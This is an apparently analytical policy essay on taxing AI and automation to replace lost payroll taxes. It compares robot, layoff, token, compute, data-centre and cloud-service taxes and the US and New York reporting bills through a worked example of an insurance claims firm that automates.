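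Kidd hasn't given a rate there, but the robot in the example could be charged a substantial fee and still cost much less than the housekeeper. If $28 is the housekeeper's hourly wage, Social Security and Medicare taxes on it come to about $4.28 an hour. Charging the same for the robot would raise its hourly cost from $2 to $6.28, less than a quarter of the housekeeper's. At two rooms an hour, the fee would be $2.14 a room.

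The hotel would have to declare how many rooms its robots had cleaned. This is a better record than a count of robots because it reflects the amount of work done, and officials could check it against other records. Each checkout leaves a room to clean, so the number of rooms cleaned should roughly match the number of bookings, and many American hotels already report room sales for local lodging taxes. If the hotel rents its robots, the rental company may also have a log of their work, although it might not want to share it for fear of losing a customer.

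A fee per task is weak mainly because tasks are hard to count. When a robot cleans a hotel room, changing the sheets, cleaning the bathroom and restocking the soap could count as three tasks or one. The fee would encourage the hotel to combine them, so the law would need a regularly updated list of standard tasks for every trade. The hotel could also try to avoid the fee by having a person walk through each room at the end and claiming that the robot had only helped.

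Kidd leaves AI software out of his proposal for a similar reason. As firms build AI into their work, he argues, it becomes harder to tell where the AI stops and human interpretation starts. This is true of an office where a clerk edits letters that software drafted, but less true of the claims firm, where software handles most claims from beginning to end. The firm could count those claims, and the tax authority could check the total against the firm's invoices to insurers. A fee of about 86 cents a claim on all 2 million would replace the lost payroll taxes. It would be harder to classify the claims that one of the 12 employees looked at, and the firm could create as many of those as it wanted by having someone click "approve".

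### What counts as one robot?

All of these designs need a clear definition of what they tax. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the think tank American Action Forum, asked, "What counts as one robot?" He had the same worry about tokens, and argued that a tax is in trouble if officials can't identify what they are taxing.

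Lawmakers could define a factory robot by its weight or number of joints and accept some odd results in borderline cases. Software is harder to define. Suppose a claims firm has paid for the same office package for ten years, and one spring the vendor adds an agent that can settle simple claims. The firm hasn't bought a robot, and its invoice hasn't changed. That summer an update lets the agent approve payments, and the program that used to assist a clerk now replaces her. The same underlying model also works for three rival firms and a bank, so anyone counting software agents would have to decide whether it is one robot, five, or as many as there are conversations open at that moment.

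Bogenschneider suggests that it may get easier to define what to tax as firms move from machines that follow fixed instructions to agents that act with some independence. Lawmakers could tax the independent ones. But a firm can change how independent its agents are, for example by adding a human approval step that takes two seconds.

The best reply to Holtz-Eakin is to tax a broader category of capital instead of trying to identify robots. American tax law already separates equipment, software and buildings, so a government could raise the tax on all equipment and software without deciding which of it replaced workers. It could also tax the profits. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* argues that strengthening taxes on capital income, where much of the gain from AI will probably go, would likely work better than a new tax on AI alone. Holtz-Eakin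 himself points out that there will still be income and consumption for governments to tax.

Broad taxes also have gaps. Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a law professor at George Washington University, told Bloomberg Government that the corporate income tax already fails to tax large multinationals properly. Ramzanali adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI aren't profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. The three companies still have to file returns, so officials can see their reported sales and costs even in years when no tax is due.

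A broad tax on capital can raise money without requiring a definition of a robot, but it loses the information that a robot tax might have produced. A return that lists all of a firm's software doesn't separate an agent that settles claims from the program that prints the letters, and rented AI isn't the firm's capital. When the claims firm had 200 employees, it owned about 200 desks and 200 computers. With 12 employees, it needs about 12 of each, so a tax office that used capital as a sign of automation would conclude that the firm had become less automated.

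## Reporting and taxing the jobs that AI replaces

A lost job is easier to identify than a robot. When the claims firm automated, 188 named people disappeared from the state's wage records. Some proposals therefore focus on lost jobs. A government could tax a firm for cutting them, or just require it to report that AI was the reason.

### Taxing the layoff

The United States already has something like a layoff tax. States generally charge an employer higher unemployment insurance contributions if more of its former workers have claimed benefits. Officials don't need to know whether software took over the work, and they learn about the layoff from the worker's claim. A government could raise these charges, but a firm that laid off workers because it lost its biggest customer would then pay as much as one that laid off the same number because it automated.

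New York State Senator Michelle Hinchey's 2025 bill included a tax only on companies that replaced staff with AI, according to the National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026). She later dropped the tax because, she said, its supporters could not explain clearly enough where the money would go. Oliver Roberts, a specialist in AI law who worked with her on the revisions, objected to penalising companies for adopting productive technology.

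Such a tax would also be easy to avoid. Suppose it equalled one year of Social Security and Medicare taxes on the old wage, or $9,180 for each clerk. The claims firm would owe about $1.7 million if it blamed the job losses on software and nothing if it blamed them on a reorganisation. The wage records would show that 188 jobs had gone, but not why. Even an honest firm would report only once, because in its second year with 12 employees it would have no new losses to declare. Under the old system, it filed a payroll return every quarter.

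*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a House bill that would tax major AI companies at a rate that rises with national unemployment. The tax would start at 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever yields more. Officials wouldn't have to determine whether AI caused a firm's layoffs, because the bill doesn't ask any firm about them. The claims firm couldn't influence the unemployment rate, but officials also wouldn't learn anything about the firm from it.

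### Three bills in the Senate

Other bills would collect information instead of money. The main three differ most in who has to report.

| | AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Workforce Transparency Act of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Public companies and federal agencies; private companies only if the Labor Department adds them | Employers that must give notice of a mass layoff | AI providers and business customers that volunteer |
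| What they report | Jobs cut, added or left unfilled because of AI, and workers in retraining | Whether AI was a substantial factor, and its estimated share of the job losses | What kinds of task people use AI for, by place, age group and period |
| How often | Every quarter, within 30 days of its end | With each notice | When they choose, using data at least 91 days old |
| Status in early December 2026 | In committee since November 2025 | Subcommittee hearing in July 2026 | In committee since April 2026 |

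The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Mark Warner, comes closest to a regular payroll return. It counts jobs lost or left unfilled for reasons "substantially due" to AI, but sets no penalty for a wrong figure or a missing report. The Labor Department would have 180 days to decide which private companies to include, and could choose them by headcount, revenue or industry. A headcount threshold would probably exempt the claims firm as soon as it automated, while a revenue threshold might not. House members introduced their own version in June 2026.

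The U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* would add a statement to the federal mass-layoff notice. Employers would name the type of AI they used, describe how they used it, give a good-faith estimate of the percentage of job losses due to it, and list any retraining they had offered first. The wording covers mass layoffs, which existing law defines separately from the closing of a whole site or unit. On a literal reading, a company that shut its entire claims department wouldn't have to mention AI. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) covered the July hearing.

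The U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), also sponsored by Warner, has no question about layoffs. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support it, according to FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts*. AI providers are third parties, so in principle officials could use their data to check what customers report. But the bill bars providers from submitting anything that identifies an employer, so officials might learn how much insurance work people do with AI but not which insurers use it. The bill also forbids agencies from treating a company unfavorably for not taking part.

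None of these bills has become law. Any that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the next Congress. Democrats will control both chambers of that Congress, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

### New York's question about automation

New York's mass-layoff form asks employers whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers that answer yes must also identify the technology. Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the change in January 2025, and the state's labour department added the question that March, according to the National Law Review. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) says that employers must answer the question, on a notice usually due 90 days before the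 layoffs.

In the first year after New York began asking companies on layoff notices whether AI or automation was a cause, more than 160 companies filed notices and none answered yes. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Related Layoffs Test New York’s Ability to Track Job Losses* (2026) reports that the state labor department confirmed this, and that the filers included Amazon and Goldman Sachs, which both use AI in their operations.

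All 160 companies could have truthfully answered no if AI layoffs are rare enough. If automation had contributed to layoffs at 1 company in 100, and every company answered truthfully, there would be a 20% chance (0.99^160) that all 160 would answer no. If it had contributed at 1 company in 20, the chance would be below 1 in 3,000.

Estimates of the share of layoffs caused by AI vary widely. Employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of the total, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas reported in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). But in a Gallup poll published in June 2026, only 1% of laid-off workers named AI as the primary reason. New York's question should catch more cases than Gallup's, since technology only has to have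 contributed. Some of the 160 companies therefore probably had a reason to say yes and didn't, although the figures don't show how many.

Employers have little to gain from ticking the box, since a yes brings bad publicity and might one day bring a tax. Investors may react better to the same news. Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders that AI was behind a cut from about 10,000 staff to fewer than 6,000. Oracle reported in its annual filing to the US securities regulator that AI had reduced its workforce. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, blames the lack of guidance on what counts, and said that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" until that changes.

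Since then, New York's legislature has passed the AI Labor Information Act, which would require a much longer questionnaire. The act is Hinchey's bill with the tax removed. It would apply to businesses with more than 50 employees and to all publicly traded companies operating in the state. Each year they would estimate how many people they had displaced, hired or not replaced because of AI, and whose hours had changed. They would also describe the tasks AI performed and any human oversight. Businesses could be fined up to $500 a day for failing to report, though reporting zero would count as reporting. Hochul has until the end of 2026 to sign or veto the bill. If she signs, the first reports will be due on 1 March 2027.

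California requires a more detailed layoff notice. Under a law signed on 30 September 2026, employers must identify the jobs that AI or other automation has replaced, the functions it will take over and the type of technology, according to the National Law Review's *California Amends Cal/WARN Act to Require AI and Automation Disclosures*. Workers also receive the notice, headed "This notice is for a technology displacement", so they can dispute what it contains. The requirement starts on 1 January 2027 according to that article, but in July 2027 according to Giella. Connecticut's new rules on AI and layoff notices took effect in October 2026.

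### Why the cause is hard to establish

AI has replaced a job if the firm would have kept that job without AI. Nobody can observe what the firm would have done without AI, so even an honest manager has to guess which jobs AI replaced.

Suppose the claims firm installs AI agents in the same month that it loses an insurer that sent it a quarter of its claims, and it dismisses 191 of its 200 employees. Without the agents, the firm would have cut 50 jobs because of the lost contract, so AI accounts for the other 141, or 74% of the dismissals. But the agents would have replaced 188 clerks even if the insurer had stayed, which makes AI's share 98%. The firm could report either percentage in good faith under the PREPARE Act.

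A firm can cut jobs without dismissing anyone. If a firm with 200 clerks loses a fifth of them each year and hires no replacements, 72 of those jobs are gone after two years, without any mass-layoff notice. The Clarity Act would cover jobs that a company decides not to refill, but only if someone held them in the previous quarter. A company that put off each decision for six months could leave those jobs out of its reports.

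When a company outsources work to an automated firm, the company that cuts the jobs isn't the one using the AI. An insurer might close its claims department and send the work to an automated claims firm. The insurer would truthfully report that it had outsourced the work, and the claims firm that it hadn't dismissed anyone. Gallup warned of a similar problem with reorganisations, since AI can make a broad restructuring possible without the employer describing the cuts as AI-driven.

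David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, makes a related criticism of New York's annual report. He argues that, apart from clear cases such as chatbots replacing support staff, most AI tools make workers more productive instead of replacing them, and that the bill doesn't distinguish between the two. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, expects firms' answers to be inaccurate or unhelpful and would rather have the state work with AI labs. These are good objections to treating the sum of firms' estimates as a measurement, but they are weaker against collecting the description of tasks, which a firm can give without guessing what it would have done without AI.

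Dismissed clerks are the obvious people to contradict an employer's account of why it cut their jobs, but they know less about the cause than about their own wages. A clerk may know that she spent her last months correcting letters drafted by software. She may not know whether management would have cut her job anyway, and she'd usually get the same unemployment benefit either way. She would have more reason to speak up if workers displaced by AI got extra help. The PREPARE Act would commission a study of such a programme, including what evidence workers would need to qualify and what the government can learn from its past help for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade. If the programme existed and employers also paid a tax on AI layoffs, the two sides' interests would conflict, as they partly do over wages, but workers would have a reason to exaggerate AI's role.

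### A competitor that starts with 12 people

The claims firm at least has 188 former employees. A competitor could open with 12 people and AI agents, and settle 2 million claims in its first full year. Because it would never have dismissed anyone or left a clerk's job unfilled, it would look on the state's forms like a small business that had created 12 jobs.

A newer firm that uses AI may have taken its customers from an older firm with 200 clerks, which then closes. The older firm gives notice and truthfully explains that it lost its contracts. Neither firm reports that AI led to the loss of the 200 jobs.

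The competitor is also too small for most of the rules, and so is the claims firm once it has automated. New York requires layoff notices from employers with as few as 50 staff, half the federal threshold, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* (2025). The state's proposed annual report would cover private businesses only if they have more than 50 staff.

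A layoff tax would make this worse because it would charge a firm that automated but not one that started out automated. The owners of the claims firm might do better to close it and open a new company with 12 staff. Wage records would be little help in tracing the new company, since only 12 of the 200 workers would move to it.

### Reporting facts instead of causes

The best answer to the attribution problem is to stop asking firms for causes. Firms could instead report their headcount, output and vacancies, and officials could draw their own conclusions.

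The state already knows how many people each firm employs, so it would be useful for firms to report their output too. The claims firm settled 10,000 claims per employee when it had 200 employees, and settles about 167,000 per employee now that it has 12. The new competitor would show the same ratio in its first full year, even though it had never replaced anyone. The insurers know how many claims they sent to each firm, so they could contradict a false figure. But the reporting requirement would have to depend on output or revenue to cover either firm, because a headcount threshold would exclude both.

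Few industries have a unit of output as easy to count as an insurance claim. Revenue is easier to compare, but it changes with prices. If the claims firm charged $9 a claim throughout, its revenue per employee would rise from $90,000 to $1.5 million. If competition pushed the fee down to $3, revenue per employee would be only $500,000 for the same number of claims.

Vacancies are also less reliable than they look, because a firm can advertise jobs it doesn't mean to fill. New York's legislature has passed a bill on these "ghost jobs" that would make employers with at least 100 staff state in each advertisement whether they intend to fill the post within 90 days, according to the National Law Review's *Governor Hochul Re-Elected* (2026). New-hire reports would be a better check, since they show whether anyone started work.

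Governments could get more from records they already collect. The PREPARE Act would allow small pilot projects that add job titles or occupation codes to wage records. An official could then see that a firm had lost nearly all its claims clerks but kept its managers. Mondaq's *AI In The Empire State, Two Bills Could Create New Compliance Obligations* (2026) reports that California has announced a tracker of AI-related unemployment based on unemployment insurance claims. The tracker doesn't depend on employers' explanations, but people whom a new competitor never hired won't appear as having lost a job there.

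Officials can tell from a high ratio of output to staff that employees aren't doing most of the work, but not who or what is doing it. A firm with 12 managers and 188 contractors abroad could report the same headcount and the same 2 million claims as one with 12 managers and AI agents. To distinguish between them, officials would need to know whether each firm was paying for contractors or for AI inference.

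## How taxes on tokens, computing power and AI spending work

Suppose an AI agent at the claims firm receives a photograph of a dented car door. It sends the picture and the policy wording to the provider's model, which breaks them into tokens and returns an answer as more tokens. The model runs on chips that use electricity in a data centre, which may belong to the provider or to a cloud company that rents out computing power. At the end of the month, the provider bills the claims firm for the tokens its agents sent and received. A government could tax any of these steps, and its choice would decide who files the return and whether the claims firm's name appears on it.

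### Where the meter could sit

Electricity is the easiest thing to measure. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes a bill from Representative Andrea Salinas that would charge one cent per kilowatt-hour on power used by data centres with more than a megawatt of capacity. Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies about 176 billion kilowatt-hours of taxed use. A data centre would struggle to underreport its use because the electricity company also keeps readings. But those readings cover everything in the building, including email storage and film streaming, not just AI, and would tell the tax office nothing about the data centre's customers.

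Officials could instead tax the work the chips do, measured in chip-hours or in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic calculations a chip performs. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) point out in *Position* that large cloud companies already collect data on how much computing power their servers supply and whether it goes to training or inference. A cloud company's tax return could list its customers, but many would be AI companies, and the claims firm would appear only if it rented the chips itself. The tax would also depend on how efficiently the model runs. In Irwin and colleagues' example, a provider that improves its model to write the same 1,000 tokens with half the operations pays half the tax.

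Governments could also tax a data centre's income. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* suggests a tax in the low single digits on operators' gross receipts, meaning all their sales with no deduction for costs. Senator Ron Wyden, who will chair the committee in the next Congress, has since released draft legislation that leaves the rate open, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego has proposed 10%.

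A company that runs its own AI service in its own data centre makes no sale that this tax would apply to. For the largest operators, the committee staff would therefore estimate minimum receipts by adding a profit margin to the cost of buildings, equipment, rent, wages and electricity. The same rule would apply to any data centre where a customer that spends at least $2 billion a year on data centre services uses more than half the capacity. Officials would have to identify the biggest customers to apply it. The claims firm would not qualify, because the $2 billion threshold is about 3,300 times its AI bill.

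The staff proposal comes closest to payroll reporting where it discusses data centres in space. If an operator argued that its orbiting data centre was outside the United States, a withholding tax would apply to payments from American customers. The payer normally has to file a return when tax is withheld, so each customer would have to report what it had paid, much as an employer reports wages.

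A government could also tax the tokens that the provider counts, charging either a fixed amount per token or a percentage of the price. These have different effects because providers' tokens differ in size. If one provider cuts text into pieces half as long as a rival's and charges half as much for each, its customers pay twice as much tax on the same text under a fixed charge, but the same tax under a percentage. In either case, the provider can calculate the tax from the total, although it also knows how many tokens each customer used.

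A provider that owes tax on its revenue needs to report only one figure a year, the total of its customers' bills. If customers owe the tax on their purchases instead, the provider may still collect it and pay the tax office a single sum. The tax office therefore routinely sees an individual firm's AI spending only if the provider has to list its customers or the firm has to file its own return.

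### The House bill

U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) is the House bill, already mentioned, that would tie the tax rate to unemployment. Representative Greg Casar introduced it on 6 August, and like the Senate's bills on layoffs, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* gives the main terms. Companies that develop, modify or sell access to certain foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) would pay the tax every year, with exclusions for some research and nonprofit uses. Each company would calculate two amounts and pay the larger:

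- 2% of the fair market value of the tokens its models processed
- 3% of what it received for AI services, including certain transactions with related companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also suggested a tax of 3% of revenue from the use of models, Osmonbekov reports. Both of the bill's rates rise when unemployment is above 5% on a measure called U-4, which includes people who have given up looking for work.

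At low unemployment, a company pays the larger of 2% of the value of its tokens and 3% of its AI revenue, including related-company transactions. The token calculation therefore applies only if the tokens are worth more than 1.5 times the AI revenue.

A company that sells all its tokens at the market price has roughly equal *V* and *R*, so it pays on revenue. If both are $10 billion, the revenue calculation gives $300 million and the token calculation $200 million. The token calculation gives the higher tax only if the company processes many tokens that nobody pays full price for, perhaps because it has many free users or its own engineers use the model heavily. Another $6 billion of such tokens would raise *V* to $16 billion and the tax to $320 million.

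Whether those tokens count depends on the wording. PolicyRisk describes a tax on tokens processed, while the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) refers to the tokens companies sell. If only sold tokens count, the token calculation matters only for a company whose customers pay, on average, less than two thirds of the market price.

Casar wants two calculations because companies might otherwise avoid the tax by changing what they call a token, according to an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*. A tax on the value of tokens already gives some protection, because a token twice as large would presumably sell for about twice as much. The revenue calculation gives more, because a company's revenue doesn't depend on how it counts tokens.

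The bill differs from Casar's first proposal. *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (Casar, 2026) proposed measuring both tokens and computing power, and charging a higher rate for AI used by big corporations than by individuals. To apply the higher rate, providers would have had to sort their customers and report how much each group used. The summaries of the bill from PolicyRisk and Casar's office don't mention this split. According to these summaries, the tax office would need only two totals a year from each AI company, and the claims firm's $600,000 would be included in its provider's totals without being reported separately. However, the Treasury would write the detailed rules and could ask for more information.

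The bill might require an ordinary firm to file if it used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Casar's office says the company deploying such a model pays the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. The claims firm would then have to report its AI use, but only if it accepted that it was using the model to save on staff. None of the 160 companies that filed layoff notices in New York made a similar admission, even though no tax depended on their answer.

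### A token tax that leaves out businesses

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, charged as a percentage on top of the provider's price. The rate would vary between families of models, and AI companies with revenue below a threshold would be exempt. The money would go to the country where the customer is billed, even if the data centre is somewhere else. Countries that buy a lot of AI but host little of it could therefore still collect the tax, and companies couldn't reduce it by moving their data centres abroad.

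The cloud company that runs the model would collect the tax. It would log the tokens, compare its log with the provider's figures in up to three stages of audit, and report the result to the government. Officials would then have a second count of the tokens instead of relying on the provider's own return. But the cloud company might not be very independent of the provider. Google, for example, runs its own models in its own data centres. Irwin and colleagues would impose the same duties on a combined company like this, so it would be checking its own figures.

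Their tax would apply only to final consumption. Someone who subscribes to a chatbot at home would pay it, but a business that rents a model to serve other businesses would not. Korinek and Lockwood also want token taxes to exempt sales between businesses, because the tax would otherwise cascade. A business that pays tax on its inputs tends to raise its prices, and the next business pays tax on the higher price, so the final price includes several layers of tax. Taxing some inputs also gives firms a reason to choose untaxed ones, even if they are worse.

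The exemption makes sense if the aim is to raise money efficiently, but it fits badly with Irwin and colleagues' description of the token tax as a kind of robot tax. The claims firm that replaced 188 clerks would pay nothing, because it is a business that sells to insurers. Irwin and colleagues also discuss whether companies that replace workers with AI would pass the tax on to consumers, which assumes that those companies pay it.

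The exemption would also remove the record of how firms use AI. Officials would learn how many tokens people buy for themselves, but not how many firms use for work that employees once did. Providers would need some proof that a customer was a business, perhaps a tax number, and could use it to compile a list of business customers. But the tax office would not receive that list unless the law required providers to send it.

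A value-added tax, which most rich countries have, avoids cascading while keeping a record of the purchase. If the government charged a 3% value-added tax on AI services, the provider would add $18,000 to the claims firm's annual bill and pass it on to the tax office. The claims firm would then subtract that amount from the tax it owed on its own sales to insurers. The government would collect nothing overall from the firm's purchase, as under an exemption, but both companies would have filed returns that covered it.

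Their interests would also partly conflict. The claims firm would want to report all its AI spending, because each dollar it left out would cost it three cents. The provider would save tax by leaving out a sale, but its customer's claim could reveal the omission. This resembles the relationship between an employer and a worker more closely than anything in the House bill does.

An ordinary value-added tax return wouldn't show how much a firm spends on AI, because it adds up all of the firm's purchases. The government would have to give AI services their own line or collect the invoices. The credit also doesn't work for businesses whose own services are exempt. Insurance is generally exempt in Europe, so insurers can't reclaim the tax on most of their purchases. Some of the cascading that Korinek and Lockwood want to avoid would remain, and insurers would have less reason to report what they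 bought.

### Taxes that already cover cloud software

Some American governments already tax businesses on the computing they rent. According to EY (2026), Chicago raised its tax on leased property, which covers cloud software and infrastructure, from 11% to 15% in January 2026. The city treats these services as "nonpossessory computer leases". ORBA, an accounting firm, describes such leases as arrangements where a customer uses a provider's computer and software to enter, change or retrieve data. An AI model rented over the internet seems to fit that description.

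If all of the claims firm's AI spending were taxable in Chicago, the firm would owe $90,000 a year. The city's rate is almost the same as the 15.3% federal payroll tax on wages, and the city didn't have to define "robot" to charge the tax.

Maryland's tax is lower but covers a broad range of services. Since 1 July 2025, the state has charged 3% on certain data and IT services, the Maryland Comptroller (2025) announced. The law uses standard industry codes to define these services and software publishing. The Maryland Comptroller's *Technical Bulletin No. 56* (2025) applies the tax according to the service sold, regardless of the industry the seller normally reports. The same budget law ended an exemption for software sold to businesses, as Withum's *Maryland Budget Imposes Sales Tax on Data and IT Services* explains. So Maryland has done the opposite of what Korinek and Lockwood recommend.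 The state expected the tax to raise $500 million in fiscal 2026, according to VATupdate (2025). At 3%, that implies taxable sales of nearly $17 billion.

In both places the seller normally collects the tax and pays a single total for all its local customers, so their names stay in its records unless an auditor asks for them. But if a provider fails to collect Chicago's tax, the customer has to file a return and pay the tax itself, according to the city's guidance. Chicago therefore gets a return in the customer's name mainly in those cases.

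Chicago exempts leases between members of the same related group, according to the City of Chicago's *Tax Rulings*, but Maryland has no exemption for sales to affiliated companies. If a large insurer set up a subsidiary to run its AI agents and charged the rest of the group for their work, those charges would be taxable in Maryland but might not be in Chicago.

Location is a harder problem for both. Chicago taxes only customers in the city, and a business that uses software in several cities can pay only on the Chicago share. That share is fairly easy to estimate when employees use the software, since the business can count them by office. An agent that settles claims unsupervised on a server has no obvious office. A firm could assign its work to the location of the remaining employees, the company's headquarters or the customers' addresses, and each choice might give a different tax bill.

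Even if every customer filed its own return, a government would learn little about AI use from these taxes. Chicago's covers file storage and accounting software as well as AI models, so a firm's tax bill could double because it had moved its old records to the cloud. The two taxes do show that a government can tax businesses' cloud spending without first finding out what they use it for.

### What the claims firm would pay

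Automation cut the claims firm's Social Security and Medicare taxes by $1,725,840 a year. A 3% tax on its $600,000 of AI spending would bring in $18,000, about 1% of the lost revenue. The table compares this tax with the other designs. The electricity figure assumes that a tenth of the AI spending goes to electricity at eight cents a kilowatt-hour.

| Tax | Amount per year | Who normally files |
|---|---|---|
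| Payroll taxes lost | $1,725,840 | The claims firm |
| Chicago's 15% | $90,000 | The provider |
| House bill at 3% of revenue | $18,000 | The provider |
| Maryland's 3% | $18,000 | The provider |
| One cent per kilowatt-hour | About $7,500 | The data centre or its electricity supplier |
| Irwin and colleagues' token tax | $0 | The cloud company |

A tax on AI spending would need a rate of about 288% to replace the claims firm's lost payroll taxes. Osmonbekov reports that Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has offered to pay 10% on his company's use of AI tokens. Even that rate would raise only $60,000 from the claims firm, because its inference costs a twentieth of what its payroll used to. If the price of inference halves next year, the revenue from a percentage tax halves too, even though the 188 jobs are still gone.

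A small tax can still produce a useful record. Employers file some forms, such as new-hire reports, that involve no tax payment. But tax offices tend to assign auditors to cases where more money is at stake. If a firm owes only $18,000, it has little reason to lie and the IRS has little reason to check, so a mistake in the figures could go uncorrected for years.

### The case against taxing an input

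Economists' main objection is that these taxes fall on something firms mostly use to make other things. The Tax Foundation warns that a gross receipts tax accumulates because it applies at every stage of production. The Cato Institute (2026) quotes the economist Brian Albrecht calling a compute tax "about as bad as a tax can be".

If half of the claims firm's $600,000 AI bill pays for data centre services, and every company passes its taxes on in full, Gallego's 10% tax on the data centre would add $30,000 to the bill. A 3% tax on the provider would add another $18,900, and Chicago's 15% tax would add $97,335. The total is $146,235, or about 24% of the original bill. Only $8,235 of that is tax on other taxes, so most of this firm's burden would come from the rates themselves. Taxing other taxes could matter more for competition, since a company that owned both the model and the data centre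 might avoid a layer of tax that its smaller rivals had to pay.

When asked why he wouldn't raise corporate taxes instead, Casar replied that an AI tax grows as firms use more AI, while profits may have nothing to do with AI use. He has also argued that an AI tax works even if employers dismiss workers before AI companies make a profit. That is a fair point about AI companies, but the firm that dismisses the workers may be very profitable. If the claims firm kept all its savings on wages and payroll taxes, minus the cost of inference, its annual profit would rise by about $11.5 million. A 21% tax on that is $2.4 million, which is more than the payroll taxes the firm no longer pays. That tax wouldn't quite cover the clerks' lost income tax as well, at the average rate of about 10% that Acemoglu and colleagues used. But if competition forced the firm to cut its fees, the savings would go to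 the insurers or their customers, and the extra corporate tax would shrink or be paid by someone else.

The Tax Policy Center makes a different objection, that slowing AI down and raising money are conflicting goals. A tax high enough to discourage AI use shrinks its own base, and one that raises substantial revenue probably does little to slow AI down. Casar accepts part of this and calls slower adoption by big companies "a feature as much as a bug", because it would give workers time to adapt. But a 3% tax would do very little to slow adoption at the claims firm, because it would raise the firm's inference cost from 30 cents a claim to just under 31.

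Higher rates would also affect good uses of AI. PYMNTS reports that the economist Pascual Restrepo warned a compute tax would make drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection more expensive. In *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, ITIF argues that the tax would also discourage small firms from adopting AI and drive data centres to countries such as Brazil and Mexico. ITIF disputes the need for new revenue too, calculating that labour's share of income would have to fall by five percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined. The threat of relocation is a strong argument against taxing electricity or chips, but a much weaker one against taxing the customer's bill, since the claims firm would pay the same wherever the model ran.

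Some economists see a case for taxing compute. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, model an economy in which AI can do every essential task. Hardware such as chips and robots becomes the scarce input, and its owners receive a growing share of all income. In their model, taxing that income to fund payments to everyone is one of the few policies that lastingly reduce inequality. This conclusion depends on AI replacing nearly all human work, whereas Korinek and Lockwood advise against compute taxes at an earlier stage, when people still do much of the work.

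Irwin and colleagues would address the risk to innovation by phasing the tax in once AI profits had become very large. That may be good economics, but it would leave the government without returns from the years when firms were replacing their staff. They also concede that the tax would be expensive to administer, but argue that the revenue would easily justify the expense. But a tax that credits or exempts business purchases collects almost nothing from firms like this one, so a government that wanted their returns would have to argue that the information alone was worth the cost of the paperwork.

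## What tokens and AI spending say about the work done

If the tax office received the claims firm's AI figures, it could easily calculate the firm's token use and spending. Settling a claim takes 20,000 tokens on average, so 2 million claims a year take 40 billion tokens. At $15 per million tokens, that costs $600,000.

An official can roughly estimate the amount of work from a firm's payroll, but it is harder to do so from its AI spending. A wage bill of $12 million can't be paying for 2,000 full-time clerks, because hardly anyone would work for $6,000 a year. The price of AI has no such minimum. If the firm switched to a model that cost a fiftieth as much per task, it would pay $12,000 for the same 2 million claims.

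Models that far apart in cost are already on sale, even from the same company. Artificial Analysis' *Meta*, an independent tester's comparison of Meta's models from late November 2026, put the average cost of a test task at $6.95 for Muse Wonder and $0.14 for Muse Ember, both on their "max" setting. Wonder scored 44 on the tester's capability index and Ember 36, so Ember might get some claims wrong that Wonder would settle correctly. Even if the claims firm kept the expensive model for a tenth of its claims, its bill would fall to about $70,800. A higher price also doesn't always buy a much better model. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 37, one point more than Ember, at 17 times the cost per task.

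### Why the token count changes

Each provider can write its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Irwin and colleagues point out that the same sentence can produce different counts depending on the tokenizer and the language, so the claims firm's total could change if it took on more Spanish-speaking customers. They would set separate tax rates for different languages. Tokenizers worry them less, because a token tax would encourage providers to make theirs more efficient. More efficient tokenizers may be fine for a tax, but they make the count a worse record, since it would fall while the work stayed the same. Wossnig summarises Dave Friedman's reply to the investor Mark Cuban's token tax proposal. Friedman objects that a token is only an internal accounting unit and doesn't measure work, value or energy.

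Agents use many of their tokens on rereading. The model doesn't remember the previous step, so the agent typically sends it the whole history each time. Suppose a claim starts with a 2,000-token file and each later step adds 1,000 tokens, such as a photograph or a customer's reply. Over five steps, the model reads 2,000, 3,000, 4,000, 5,000 and 6,000 tokens, or 20,000 in total, although the file never holds more than 6,000. If the file starts with *c* tokens and grows by *a* at each step, *n* steps take *nc* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens, leaving aside the model's own short replies. Ten steps would take 65,000, more than three times as many as five. Judged by tokens, an agent that asked for missing documents one at a time would therefore look much busier than one that asked for them all at once.

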